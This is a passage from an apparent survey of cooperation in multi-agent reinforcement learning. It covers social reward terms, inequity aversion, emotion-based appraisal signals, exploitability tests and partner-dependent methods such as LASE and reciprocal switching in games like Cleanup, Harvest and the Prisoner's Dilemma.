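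r̂ᵢⱼ = fᵢ(oⱼ, aⱼ, oⱼ′)

An agent that has learned that eating an apple brings a reward of 1 will assume that another agent also gets 1 for eating an apple. This is a form of projection, like Bussmann and colleagues' position swap, but here the estimates are used in standard social reward terms. An agent that only cleans might stop encountering apples and become unable to recognize their value, so each agent also keeps retraining its model on up to 2,048 of its own rewarded steps.

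The agent adds up its estimates for each of the others in a reward trace eᵢⱼ, as Hughes and colleagues' agents did with true rewards. By this measure, an agent that has just cleaned the river looks badly off, although apples will soon grow for it. Mohamed and colleagues therefore add an optional look-ahead term:

xᵢⱼ = eᵢⱼ + m·γ·Vᵢ(oⱼ′), where m = (1 − γ)/(1 − γλ)

Vᵢ is agent i's critic, the network that estimates the agent's own future return. Here agent i uses it to estimate the return it would expect in the other agent's position. The factor m puts expected future return on the same scale as the trace of past rewards. With γ = 0.99 and γλ = 0.975, m is 0.4. An agent that eats an apple on every step has a trace near 40 and an expected future return of 100, which becomes 40 when multiplied by m.

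Suppose an eater has a trace of 20 and a future return of 30, while a cleaner has a trace of 5 and a future return of 60. The eater is 15 ahead on traces alone. With the look-ahead, the totals are about 32 and 29, so the eater is only 3 ahead. The lead shrinks only because the critic gives the cleaner's position a higher value than the eater's.

### In the reward or in the policy update

Mohamed and colleagues test two ways of using these estimates. The first adds the social term F to the agent's reward, as earlier methods do:

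uᵢ = rᵢ + Fᵢ(xᵢ₁, …, xᵢₙ)

The second leaves the reward alone and changes the policy update. An agent normally makes an action more or less likely according to its advantage, which measures how much better things went than the critic expected. Mohamed and colleagues' agents calculate a similar score for each of the others, starting from the error at each step:

δᵢⱼ = r̂ᵢⱼ + γ·Vᵢ(oⱼ′) − Vᵢ(oⱼ)

The score Aᵢⱼ is the sum of these errors from the current step onwards, with later ones counting less. For a benevolent agent, the number that replaces the advantage is

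Ψᵢ = Aᵢᵢ + α·(average of Aᵢⱼ over the other agents)

after rescaling so that all the scores are comparable. If the agent strips an apple patch, the other agents' positions lose value and their scores fall. Stripping the patch then gets less credit, and the agent becomes less likely to do it again.

Inequity aversion works poorly in the update. When it is in the reward, an agent that is ahead loses return and can learn to avoid being ahead. In the update, being ahead only shifts weight from the agent's own score to the others' scores, so the agent loses nothing by staying ahead. A benevolent motive doesn't have this problem because it doesn't compare agents. It is also safer in the update than in the reward, where a bad estimate of how others are doing distorts both the policy and the critic. In the update, a bad estimate only makes the credit for actions noisier.

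The update method also has a weakness. It averages over all the other agents, so each agent's effect on any one of them counts for less as the group grows. In Escape Room with twelve agents, benevolence in the update failed completely, while inequity aversion in the reward still reached the best possible return.

### Results in three games

The agents were independent learners trained with PPO. In the main experiments they could see the whole map. Mohamed and colleagues tuned each method on three random seeds, then trained it from scratch on eight new ones.

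Escape Room had five agents and needed three at the lever. The best possible total was 17, because two agents gained 10 each and three lost 1 each. Agents without a social term earned about zero. Agents that saw the others' true rewards reached 17 with either benevolence or inequity aversion. When agents estimated those rewards instead, inequity aversion also reached 17, and benevolence in the update averaged 15.7. Benevolence in the reward failed without the look-ahead because no agent ever reached an open door, so the reward models had no rewards to learn from and the social term stayed at zero.

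The table shows average returns in Cleanup with five agents and Harvest with seven.

| Social term | Information and placement | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: poorest agent | Harvest: collective return | Harvest: poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolence | true rewards, in the reward | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Benevolence | estimates, in the update | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
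| Inequity aversion | true rewards, in the reward | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity aversion | estimates with look-ahead, in the reward | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | estimates, in the update | 590 | 40 | 212 | 27 |

Inequity-averse agents in Cleanup earned more when they used estimates of others' rewards than when they used the true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards work less well because they make an agent that has just eaten seem much better off than one that is cleaning. With a strong penalty for being better off, agents using true rewards stopped eating, so tuning selected a weak penalty.

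But accurate estimates would create the same problem. The comparison is also uneven, because only the agents with estimates had the look-ahead. Without it, their collective return fell by about half, to less than agents with true rewards earned. The advantage in this five-agent game therefore seems to come from looking ahead, not from estimating rewards. Giving the look-ahead to agents with true rewards and a full view of the map would test this, but Mohamed and colleagues don't report doing so. They acknowledge that they haven't tested their explanation directly.

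In Harvest, inequity-averse agents with true rewards averaged −1,935, with a 95 per cent interval of ±4,576. Seven runs that earned about nothing and one that lost about 15,500 would give these figures, and a loss that large would take roughly 300 hits with the fining beam per episode. A single run may therefore account for almost the whole loss, while in the others the agents probably almost stopped harvesting. Benevolent agents with estimates in the reward and no look-ahead averaged −1,604, with an equally wide interval, so fights with the beam don't seem to be limited to inequity-averse agents.

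In Harvest, agents with benevolence in the update earned roughly twice the return of agents without a social term. On average, they ate their apples at step 195 instead of step 46, still far earlier than the step 500 or so of a group that eats steadily.

Mohamed and colleagues also ran a control in Harvest that ignored the other agents and only rescaled each agent's own reward. The agents earned 302 in total, the poorest earned 31, and their Nash welfare was the highest of any method in that game. A fair outcome in Harvest is therefore not good evidence that a social motive is working, and some of the smaller gains in return could come from rescaling.

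### Who does the work

The most productive Cleanup group consisted of benevolent agents with true rewards. Two of them did nearly all the cleaning, and one of those two earned nothing. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and did almost no cleaning. In eight of the nine social methods that Mohamed and colleagues examined in detail, the two poorest agents did between 71 and 100 per cent of the cleaning. The roles formed early in training and didn't change afterwards.

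Only the inequity-averse agents with estimates and the look-ahead each ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. The estimates alone can't explain this, because benevolent agents with the same kind of estimates in their reward ate 1,512 apples but left their poorest member with none. Language models can also come to divide the work unevenly. In Guo and colleagues' variant of Cleanup, fewer and fewer agents did most of the cleaning.

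In Harvest, one benevolent agent with true rewards took about 560 of its group's 657 apples. In Escape Room, every successful group settled into fixed roles, with the same two agents leaving and the same three taking the penalty for pulling the lever in every episode.

Mohamed and colleagues used what they call a standing ledger to try to share the work among agents in Escape Room. Each agent keeps a running average of everyone's returns over past episodes, estimating the returns of the others. If an agent has been ahead, the ledger reduces its positive rewards. With inequity-averse agents, this raised the poorest agent's return from −1 to 1.27 per episode, but the total fell from 17 to 13.1.

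The total fell because the agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was. Each pulled the lever on the first step with probability 0.35. If they chose independently, exactly three of the five would pull with probability 10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² = 0.18, which matches the 18 per cent observed in the experiment. In a test with benevolent agents, a single shared ledger of true returns barely changed the total, so better information about past returns was not enough. The ledger didn't help in Cleanup either.

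### When agents see only part of the map

Mohamed and colleagues repeated the Cleanup and Harvest experiments with agents that saw only a 15-by-15 window around themselves. In Cleanup, benevolent agents that used estimates in the update still ate about 1,280 apples, or 1,725 when their networks had memory. Inequity-averse agents that used estimates and the look-ahead ate none without memory and about 400 with it.

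The reward estimates were still accurate, correlating at 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards. A comparison of agents without memory shows that the look-ahead caused the failure.

| Inequity-averse agents in Cleanup, partial view | Without look-ahead | With look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rewards | 111 | 0 |
| True rewards | 573 | 0 |

A reward model only has to recognize an event such as eating an apple, which looks much the same anywhere on the map. The critic has to estimate the value of a whole position, and the other agent's window may show a place that rarely appeared in the critic's training. Its errors create false gaps between agents, which an inequity-averse agent treats as real. Similar errors only add noise when the critic is used in the learning update.

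Even when agents see only part of the map, the method needs each one to receive the others' windows during training, including parts of the map outside its own view. A robot watching another robot from across a room wouldn't have this information unless the other robot shared its camera feed.

### When agents value apples differently

In the main experiments, all agents get the same rewards for the same events. Mohamed and colleagues also tested five agents in Cleanup, two of which got a reward of 2 per apple instead of 1. An agent using its own reward model then misjudges what an apple is worth to some of the others. Even so, the poorest agent got more reward when agents estimated each other's rewards than when they used the true ones: 101 instead of 1 with benevolence, and 224 instead of 117 with inequity aversion.

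This doesn't show that misjudging others' values is harmless, because even agents with true rewards, which could detect the difference, didn't act on it consistently. Under every method, the high-value agents ate about as many apples as the others and got about twice the return. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't show whether estimates would mislead an agent that would otherwise have accounted for the difference. They suggest strongly inequity-averse agents with true rewards as a better comparison, because such agents should respond to the unequal returns.

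The experiment also doesn't cover agents whose rewards come from different events. Projection fails for these agents, as it did with the cat and the wall socket. Mohamed and colleagues, like Bussmann and colleagues, propose combining projection with inference from others' choices.

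## Joy, anger and fear computed from appraisals

Yoshida and Man's agents earned a reward whenever their energy moved closer to its target. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, a survey of 52 papers by Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), reports that other researchers have called the same quantity joy. Some designers also build social motives from emotions, with agents that evaluate what has just happened, for example as unfair or as good for their goals, and use that evaluation to compute an emotion signal that affects what they learn or do. It isn't obvious that this signal adds anything to a prosocial weight or an inequity penalty.

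### From an appraisal to a reward

According to appraisal theory, an influential account in psychology, emotions arise when people evaluate what events mean for them. In these evaluations, called appraisals, people judge things such as how new an event is, whether it helps their goals and whether they can cope with it. Each emotion has its own pattern of appraisals. For instance, people feel angry when something harms their goals, they hold someone responsible, and they feel they have some power over the situation.

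For a learning agent, an appraisal is a formula that produces a number. Moerland and colleagues give the example of relevance to a goal, which one method computes as 1/(1 + d), where d is the estimated distance to the goal. Relevance is 1 at the goal, 0.5 one step away and 0.1 nine steps away. The agent's reward is then a weighted sum,

r = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

where one of the signals φ is the extrinsic reward and the others are appraisals. Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2011), in *Emotion-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used four appraisals (novelty, relevance, control and valence, which is how good or bad a situation is) and optimized their weights.

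In a social dilemma, the appraisals can cover fairness and the agent's own success. Here is a made-up rule for the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0:

1. The agent subtracts its recent average payoff, a, from its latest payoff, x.
2. It checks whether both players got the same payoff.
3. The emotion signal is x − a, but if this is positive and the payoffs were unequal, the signal is zero.
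4. The agent adds κ times the signal to its payoff.

A designer might call a positive signal joy. A negative one could be anger if the agent can retaliate and fear if it can't.

Suppose the recent average is 2. Mutual cooperation is worth 3 + κ. Exploiting a cooperator is worth 5 and brings no joy, so the agent cooperates with a cooperator if κ is above 2. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −2κ and defecting is worth 1 − κ, so the agent defects. An agent with enough advantageous inequity aversion makes the same choices.

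But the emotional agent's choices also depend on its past. After a long run of mutual defection, its average is 1, and any κ above 1 makes it cooperate with a cooperator. After a long run of mutual cooperation, its average is 3, and cooperating no longer brings any joy. If it considers only the current round, it then does better by exploiting its partner, however large κ is. An inequity penalty does not weaken in this way after repeated cooperation.

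### Emotional agents on a network

*Emotional multiagent reinforcement learning in spatial social dilemmas* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) is the best-known attempt to use appraisals in social dilemmas. In a spatial dilemma, agents interact with their neighbours on a grid or network. The paper's two-layer method gives each agent cognitive and emotional capabilities and pushes it to learn to cooperate. Moerland and colleagues list social fairness as one of the method's appraisals and say that it also uses homeostatic variables, which track an agent's own condition, such as its energy. The method therefore combines something like an inequity term with a measure of the agent's own wellbeing.

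Yu and colleagues found that the agents could reach high levels of cooperation, but only under certain circumstances. The shape of the network and the differences between agents both significantly affected what the agents learned.

Position on a network could matter so much because it determines which neighbours an agent plays. Suppose each agent on a square grid plays the same Prisoner's Dilemma with four neighbours, and a straight border separates a block of cooperators from a block of defectors. A cooperator on the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns an average of 2.25 per game. The defector facing it has one cooperating neighbour and earns an average of 2. If agents copied their most successful neighbour, cooperation would spread across this border.

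Agents that learn from their own rewards don't get this benefit from the grid. The cooperator on the border could raise its average from 2.25 to 4 by defecting, so it needs another reason to cooperate. An emotion signal can provide one, but its strength will depend on the agent's position. One in four of the border cooperator's games is unfair, while an agent deep inside the block sees only fair outcomes. The number of agents in each position varies between networks, so success on one network is weak evidence that the signal will work on another.

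### Leaving the food for someone else

Sequeira, Melo and colleagues (2011), in *Emerging Social Awareness*, studied two agents foraging on a small grid. They based the agents' social signals on PSI theory, an account of motivation that includes a need for affiliation. People satisfy this need partly through "legitimacy signals", which show that others accept their behaviour.

An agent in this game gets a reward of 1 for eating. If it goes 30 steps without food, it becomes hungry and loses 0.15 per step. It knows which agent ate last. One scenario has a single food source. After each meal, the agent that ate restarts two columns away from the food, while the other restarts five columns away. A selfish agent can therefore keep eating while the other starves. If both try to eat at once, neither succeeds.

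Sequeira and colleagues added two signals, which apply only when an agent is at the food and was the last to eat:

- The external signal applies if the other agent is there and tries to eat. It is +1 if the agent leaves the food alone and −1 if it tries to eat too.
- The internal signal is +1 if the agent leaves the food alone and −1 if it tries to eat, whether or not the other agent is there.

The agent's reward is the weighted sum of its extrinsic reward (weight θ_F), the external signal (θ_e) and the internal signal (θ_i). Sequeira and colleagues tried combinations of weights between 0 and 1 to find the one that gave the two agents the highest total extrinsic reward.

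The external signal works like a prosocial weight of θ_e/θ_F, since the agent gains θ_e when the other agent gets a meal worth 1. But it may not help much with a single food source, because the nearer agent can finish eating before the other arrives.

The internal signal gives the nearer agent an immediate reason to wait. If it is alone at the food, it gets θ_F − θ_i for eating and θ_i for waiting. Leaving later rewards aside, it waits if θ_i is more than half of θ_F. This is like advantageous inequity aversion with a very short memory, because an agent counts as ahead if it had the last meal, even if the other has eaten far more overall. An agent can also exploit the signal by standing beside the food and earning θ_i at every step, even if the other agent isn't coming and nobody benefits.

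Sequeira and colleagues report that agents learned to give up some of their own welfare and that the population did better. But they selected the weights for this result and could have given the social signals no weight, so the best combination could not have done worse than selfishness, except by chance. The more informative result is that each agent learned the behaviour individually, without reasoning about what the other would do.

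### Moods and bad results

Emotions can also affect an agent's choices without being part of its reward. In *Mood Modelling within Reinforcement Learning*, Collenette, Atkinson and colleagues added a simulated mood to Sarsa, a standard learning method that estimates an action's value from the reward and the value of the next action the agent takes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, agents with moods cooperated more and earned more than ordinary Sarsa agents, without punishments or other outside incentives.

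The gain in cooperation may have little to do with social concern. Feehan and Fatima, in *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning to Enhance Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that ordinary learners sometimes fail to reach mutual cooperation even with partners like themselves, particularly when they always choose the action with the highest estimated value. A mood could help just by making agents try cooperation more often. Researchers could test this by comparing moody agents with agents that explore equally often at random. The thesis *Approaching realism in social dilemmas* also finds that artificial mood has increased prosocial behaviour, but calls the research "fairly preliminary".

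Collins describes Svoie, a method he developed with Conor Houghton and Nirav Ajmeri in 2023. Each agent has a baseline policy based on its social value orientation, and an emotional valence that rises or falls with its recent results. The agent is more likely to be spiteful after poor results, that is, to maximize its lead over its opponent, and more likely to play a passive, inequity-averse strategy after good ones.

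Maximizing xᵢ − xⱼ is the same as having a prosocial weight of −1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a spiteful agent would defect against everyone, since defecting always improves its lead by 5. An inequity-averse agent could cooperate with a cooperator. An agent that switches between these two rewards might therefore cooperate or defect depending on how its last few games went.

Collins and colleagues tested Svoie in Colored Trails, a repeated negotiation game, against opponents drawn at random from populations with different mixes of social value orientations. Inequality was consistently lower than when agents kept to their baseline policies, and the difference was statistically significant. This makes sense because agents doing badly compete harder while those doing well hold back. But lower inequality isn't necessarily an improvement, since spite can also make outcomes more equal by reducing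 what better-off agents earn.

Svoie's valence records only how well the agent has been doing. Because opponents change, an agent that does badly against one may retaliate against the next. In appraisal theory, anger is directed at whoever seems responsible, so "bad mood" would be a more accurate name for low valence than "anger".

### Whether the emotion names matter

Researchers use the same emotion names for very different quantities. *On Playing with Emotion* (2024) uses them for fixed strategies in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The table compares these strategies with definitions from Moerland and colleagues' survey.

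| Emotion | Examples in learning agents | Strategy in the ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | the agent's needs become better satisfied | makes random offers, averaging about half, and accepts anything |
| Anger | the agent makes no progress and becomes restless | offers little and accepts only large shares |
| Fear | the agent collides with things, or remembers the worst value associated with a state | makes generous offers and accepts anything |

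Swapping the names "joy" and "fear" in the ultimatum game would not change any result. In the made-up rule above, it would not matter whether a designer called a signal of −2 anger or fear, because the agent learns only from the number. The names of appraisals are also used inconsistently. Moerland and colleagues found that researchers had measured "control" in several ways, including by how often the agent had visited a state and by its ratio of successes to failures.

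An emotion can be more useful if other agents can observe it and respond. Hoey and MacKinnon (2019), in *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit*, use a theory in which people share a sense of how good, powerful and active different kinds of people are. In surveys, for example, doctors score about 3.0 for power on a scale from −4.3 to 4.3. If one doctor talks down to another, the second doctor's apparent power falls to about −0.1. The emotion is the difference between the usual impression and the new one on all three dimensions. The second doctor might show it as exasperation. This lets the first doctor see that the problem is a loss of standing, which a single reward number would not convey, and make up for it.

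Emotional expressions can also help people understand what a robot is doing, which is one reason Moerland and colleagues give for studying them. Most of the signals in this section stay inside the agent, so they don't provide this benefit.

### Altruism under another name

Hoey and MacKinnon argue that many appraisal-based rewards are familiar methods with new names. An appraisal of novelty, for instance, amounts to an exploration bonus. They describe the signals in Sequeira and colleagues' foraging game as "direct encodings of altruistic reward functions" and add that the learned rewards suit only one domain. When researchers searched for a reward that would work in every domain, they found the extrinsic reward plus a small exploration bonus that fades as the agent learns.

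Hoey and MacKinnon's objection is largely right about the foraging game, because the designers decided that whoever ate last should give way and wrote this into the reward. The internal signal works more like a rule against eating twice in a row than like altruism, since the agent is rewarded for following it even when nobody benefits. "Altruistic" fits the external signal better. Hoey and MacKinnon do have a rival theory to defend, however, and their paper applies it to laboratory findings such as conformity, not to learning agents in social dilemmas.

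Some evidence suggests that appraisal theory identifies useful signals, regardless of what they are called. In *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Sequeira, Melo and Paiva asked whether emotional appraisals are the best addition to what an agent perceives. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) describes work of this kind, in which researchers evolved extra reward signals by genetic programming, a method that breeds and selects formulas. The evolved signals improved performance on several tasks and resembled appraisals such as valence, novelty and the ability to cope. But these appraisals concern an agent's relation to its surroundings, so the result doesn't show that emotions are a good basis for social motives.

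A better reply to the renaming objection is that emotional signals vary with context. An emotional agent may value the same pair of payoffs differently after good results than after bad ones, whereas an agent with a fixed prosocial weight always values them the same way. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* similarly criticizes a system that balances users' short-term engagement against their long-term wellbeing for using the same weights in every situation.

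This reply holds against a fixed prosocial weight but is weaker against inequity aversion, because an inequity-averse agent's concern for its partner already changes with who is ahead. If the agent keeps a reward trace, its concern also depends on past rewards. An emotion signal therefore adds something new only if it depends on more than who is ahead.

Svoie passes this test. Suppose an agent has had a run of bad results and meets an opponent that has done even worse. An inequity-averse agent would give the opponent's payoff positive weight, but a Svoie agent is more likely to be spiteful. This behaviour is different but not obviously better, because the agent's concern for others depends on its own recent results and not on how this opponent has behaved. It may therefore treat a generous opponent and a greedy one alike.

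## Exploitation and concern that depends on the partner

Neither a Svoie agent nor one with a fixed prosocial weight adjusts its concern to how its partner behaves. A selfish partner may be able to exploit this, and researchers can test whether it can by training a partner to do so.

### Testing for exploitation

An agent is exploitable if a selfish partner can gain at its expense without the agent's behaviour changing to stop it. The test has four steps:

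1. Train the social agent in the usual way, for instance with copies of itself.
2. Freeze its policy, so that it stops learning.
3. Train a selfish learner against it until the learner stops improving.
4. Compare both agents' returns with what they would get if both cooperated.

A frozen policy can still react to its partner if the agent can see what the partner has done. The table shows the test's results for three simple policies in a long repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move.

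| Frozen policy | Payoff per round with a copy of itself | What the selfish learner learns | Frozen agent's payoff | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | always defect | 0 | 5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Always defect | 1 | always defect | 1 | 1 |

Against tit-for-tat, the learner's best reply is to cooperate, provided it gives enough weight to future rewards (a discount factor above 2/3). Alternating between defecting and cooperating averages 2.5 per round, and always defecting soon yields only 1. An agent that always defects is also safe from exploitation, but it and its partner get only 1 each, so the test has to compare both returns.

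An agent's results with copies of itself don't show whether it is exploitable. Unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players both get 3 per round with their own kind, because neither ever meets a defector. In most of the experiments described so far, every agent had the same social term, so a high collective return doesn't show how they would do with a selfish partner. Some of the exceptions are discouraging. Madhushani and colleagues' selfish newcomer learned to defect against every agent it met in their Prisoner's Dilemma, and aversion to being ahead worked in Cleanup only when enough of the group had it.

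If the selfish learner is poor at learning, it may miss a way to exploit the agent, making the agent look safer than it is. Freezing the agent can make it look worse than it is. An inequity-averse agent gets more reward by defecting against a defector, but if it trained only with cooperators, it may never have learned to do so. It would probably stop cooperating if it could keep learning. An agent with a prosocial weight of 1 would go on cooperating, because its reward favours cooperation even with a defector. Running the test with and without freezing would show whether an agent can be exploited because of its training or because of its reward.

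### When one agent cares more than the other

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* tests pairs of agents that care about each other to different degrees. Each agent gives weight λ to its partner's payoff and 1 − λ to its own, equivalent to a prosocial weight of λ/(1 − λ). The agents play 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma above, choosing their moves with some randomness.

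When both agents had the same λ and learned about each other as they played, they both cooperated in 20 per cent of rounds at λ = 0.3, 53 per cent at 0.4, 83 per cent at 0.5 and 99 per cent at 0.7. This fits the earlier calculation for a single round, where cooperating with a cooperator was best when the weight w was above 2/3, which corresponds to λ = 0.4.

However, when an agent that cared (λ = 0.6) was paired with a selfish one, it kept cooperating while its partner kept defecting. It earned 4.99 points less per round than its partner, almost the largest gap possible. Across all the pairings, the gap grew with the difference in λ.

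The caring agent didn't misjudge its partner. In a further test against an opponent that always defected, it predicted the defections almost perfectly, but still earned nothing while its opponent got 5 per round. Its reward explains why. If the agent thinks its partner will cooperate with probability p, the advantage of cooperating over defecting is

5λ − 1 − p

At λ = 0.6, this is 1 if the partner is sure to cooperate and 2 if it is sure to defect. As in the single-round game, the agent therefore prefers cooperation more strongly when it expects its partner to defect, so better prediction makes the agent easier to exploit.

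Moderate concern again turns the game into Chicken. At λ = 0.3, for example, the advantage of cooperating is +0.5 with a defector and −0.5 with a cooperator. This may explain two seemingly conflicting results in the paper. With a partner at λ = 0.7, an agent at λ = 0.2 reached mutual cooperation in 49 per cent of rounds in one set of runs and 2 per cent in another. The formula gives almost exactly these figures if the agent expected defection in the first set and cooperation in the second.

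Prediction without concern never produced cooperation, but learning about a partner helped slightly when the agent had some concern. With a partner at λ = 0.7, this learning raised mutual cooperation from 47 to 53 per cent for an agent at λ = 0.4, and from 12 to 14 per cent for an agent at λ = 0.3.

Unconditional concern does have the advantage of helping a pair recover from mistakes. When one agent in a highly empathic pair defected by chance, the pair quickly returned to mutual cooperation. Two tit-for-tat players would take turns defecting after a single mistake, with an average payoff of 2.5 per round, until another mistake ended the pattern. An agent that responds to bad behaviour therefore needs some way to forgive.

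The paper proposes letting λ depend on how much the partner seems to care, but doesn't implement such an agent. The agents' initial level of concern would matter, because if each agent only matched the concern it saw in the other, two agents that started with little concern for each other would stay that way.

### Paying partners for their help

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, built LASE, an agent whose generosity depends on its partners. At each step, LASE gives part of its reward to other agents, and gives more to those whose actions helped it. It subtracts these gifts from its own reward, so the group's total reward stays the same. Each agent learns from the reward it keeps plus the gifts it receives.

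To decide how much to give agent j, agent i compares what j did with what it expected j to do:

gᵢⱼ = [Q(a) − Σ π̂ⱼ(a′)·Q(a, with j doing a′ instead)] / [(N − 1)·(Q_max − Q_min)]

Here Q(a) is agent i's estimate of its own return, given what everyone has just done. The sum is the return agent i would have expected before seeing j's action, where π̂ⱼ(a′) is the predicted probability that j takes action a′. Q_max and Q_min are agent i's estimated returns for j's most and least helpful actions, and N is the number of agents. If the result is negative, agent i gives j nothing under LASE.

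Suppose four agents play Cleanup. Agent i expects a return of 10 if j cleans, 6 if j stands still and 4 if j eats, and it predicts these actions with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Its expected return is 2 + 1.8 + 2 = 5.8. If j cleans, agent i gives j (10 − 5.8)/(3 × 6), or 23 per cent, of its own reward for that step. If j eats, agent i gives it nothing.

Agent i can't see j's policy or observations, so it relies on another form of projection. One neural network estimates j's observation from agent i's own, and a second, trained on agent i's own experience, predicts what j would do given that estimate.

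Under the formula, an agent gives more when help is less expected. If agent i had predicted cleaning with probability 0.9 and the other two actions with probability 0.05 each, its expected return would have been 9.5 and its gift under 3 per cent. In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the share an agent gives a cooperating partner is one minus the predicted probability that the partner would cooperate.

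Full cooperation between LASE agents is unstable. Kong and colleagues tested pairs of these agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2. If both agents were certain of each other's cooperation, they would give no gifts, and defecting would again yield a reward of 1.2 instead of 1. Under the paper's update rule, the agents should settle at a cooperation probability of 5/6, or about 0.83. In training, both learned to cooperate with a probability of about 0.93, slightly above that prediction, while selfish learners ended up defecting.

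### LASE among selfish agents

Kong and colleagues also placed a LASE agent in Cleanup with three agents that followed fixed rules. The LASE agent gave the most reward to the one that always cleaned, less to one that acted at random, and least to one that always went for apples. This is the intended order. But under LASE's formula, an agent that could predict the cleaner's every action would give it nothing, so the cleaner's large share seems to depend on LASE's predictions staying imperfect.

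In a harder test, one LASE agent played with three selfish learners. Groups of four selfish learners earned almost nothing. With the LASE agent, one selfish learner started cleaning in response to the gifts, while the LASE agent and the other two ate apples. For comparison, the researchers trained an agent to maximize the group's total reward and put it with three selfish learners. This group earned about as much as the one with the LASE agent, but the agent trained on total reward did all the cleaning and got no reward.

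This is good evidence that LASE can avoid exploitation in Cleanup, although the LASE agent kept learning, so this wasn't the frozen test described above. The result also depends on the selfish agents counting gifts as reward. Researchers can arrange this in a simulation, but a rival company's robot would respond only if the gift were something it already valued, such as money.

LASE has little incentive to cooperate with partners that give it nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, it ends up with more reward by defecting, whether or not such a partner cooperates. Yet its gifts can still make cooperation worthwhile for the partner, so in theory LASE could defect while the partner cooperates. The Cleanup result looks similar, since the LASE agent ate apples while another agent cleaned.

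When all four agents in Cleanup used LASE, one did all the cleaning and ate no apples, but the others gave it part of their rewards. Kong and colleagues report an equality score of 0.802, compared with 0.496 for agents trained on the group's total reward. If one agent in four earns nothing, the score can't exceed 0.75, so the 0.802 presumably includes gifts. The cleaner still earned the least extrinsic reward. Selfish agents scored slightly higher on equality, at 0.824, but earned almost nothing. In a larger version of Cleanup with eight agents, LASE groups earned about 57 in total, compared with 21 for inequity-averse agents and 0.1 for selfish ones.

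### Cooperating until the partner defects

An agent can also withdraw cooperation instead of giving up reward for it. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) builds on Lerer and Peysakhovich's idea of learning a cooperative policy and a defecting policy and switching between them. The agent learns both policies from its own reward while it plays.

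The agent first learns Q(aᵢ, aⱼ), its own expected return when it takes action aᵢ and its partner takes aⱼ. It also learns to predict its partner's response γ(aᵢ) to each of its own actions. The cooperative policy maximizes

Q(aᵢ, aⱼ) + α·Q(γ(aᵢ), aᵢ)

The second term swaps the players' positions, so the agent estimates its partner's return as what it would earn in the partner's place. (Here α is the weight on that estimate and is unrelated to inequity aversion.) The defecting policy subtracts the second term instead of adding it, so the agent tries to increase its own return and reduce its partner's.

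Morri and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma has payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. With α = 1 and a partner that is sure to cooperate, the cooperative policy assigns a value of 3 + 3 = 6 to cooperating and 4 + 0 = 4 to defecting. If the partner is sure to defect, cooperating has a value of 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting 1 + 1 = 2. The cooperative policy therefore cooperates in both cases, as an agent with a prosocial weight of 1 would.

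The switching rule protects the agent. At each step it does the following:

1. It calculates how much it would expect to earn if its partner followed the same cooperative policy as itself.
2. It subtracts the value of what the partner actually did, and adds the difference to a running total that can't fall below zero.
3. If the total passes a threshold, it follows the defecting policy for K steps, then resets the total and cooperates again.

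Suppose the cooperative policy always cooperates and the threshold is 5. Leaving later rewards aside, each defection adds 3 to the total, so two defections trigger the punishment. The partner gains 2 points from those defections but gets at most 1 point per step, instead of 3, during the punishment, so defecting leaves it worse off overall if K is at least 2. The agent then cooperates again, which gives the partner another chance.

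The table shows how agents did against a selfish PPO learner. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers are equal, both players get that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other player gets the lower number minus 2.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Traveler's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player's reward if both cooperate | 3 | 4 | 10 |
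| Always-cooperative agent against PPO: agent's reward | 0.7 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Always-cooperative agent against PPO: PPO's reward | 3.7 | 3.8 | 8.5 |
| Total for two PPO learners | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Total for a frozen switching agent and PPO | 5.99 | 8.00 | 19.3 |
| Total for a switching agent that is still learning and PPO | 5.99 | 7.98 | 16.8 |

Without switching, the agent fails the exploitability test in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the PPO learner earns more than it would from mutual cooperation, while the agent earns much less. Copies of the agent cooperated almost perfectly with each other. In the Stag Hunt, the agent loses reward but the learner doesn't gain any, so the problem there is poor coordination.

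The frozen switching agent passes the test in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The total is 4 if one player defects and 2 if both do, so an average total of 5.99 means that both cooperated almost every time. The total is less informative in the Traveler's Dilemma. If one player names 10 and the other 9, they get 7 and 11, a total of 18. The learning agent's total of 16.8 could therefore include some exploitation, and the players' separate rewards would show whether it does.

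Swapping places also worked when the two players had different payoffs. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the second player's possible payoffs were 9, 7, −2 and −4 instead of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and pairs using the cooperative policy still reached the highest total payoff. The method requires both players to have the same actions and rank the outcomes in the same order.

### Where switching falls short

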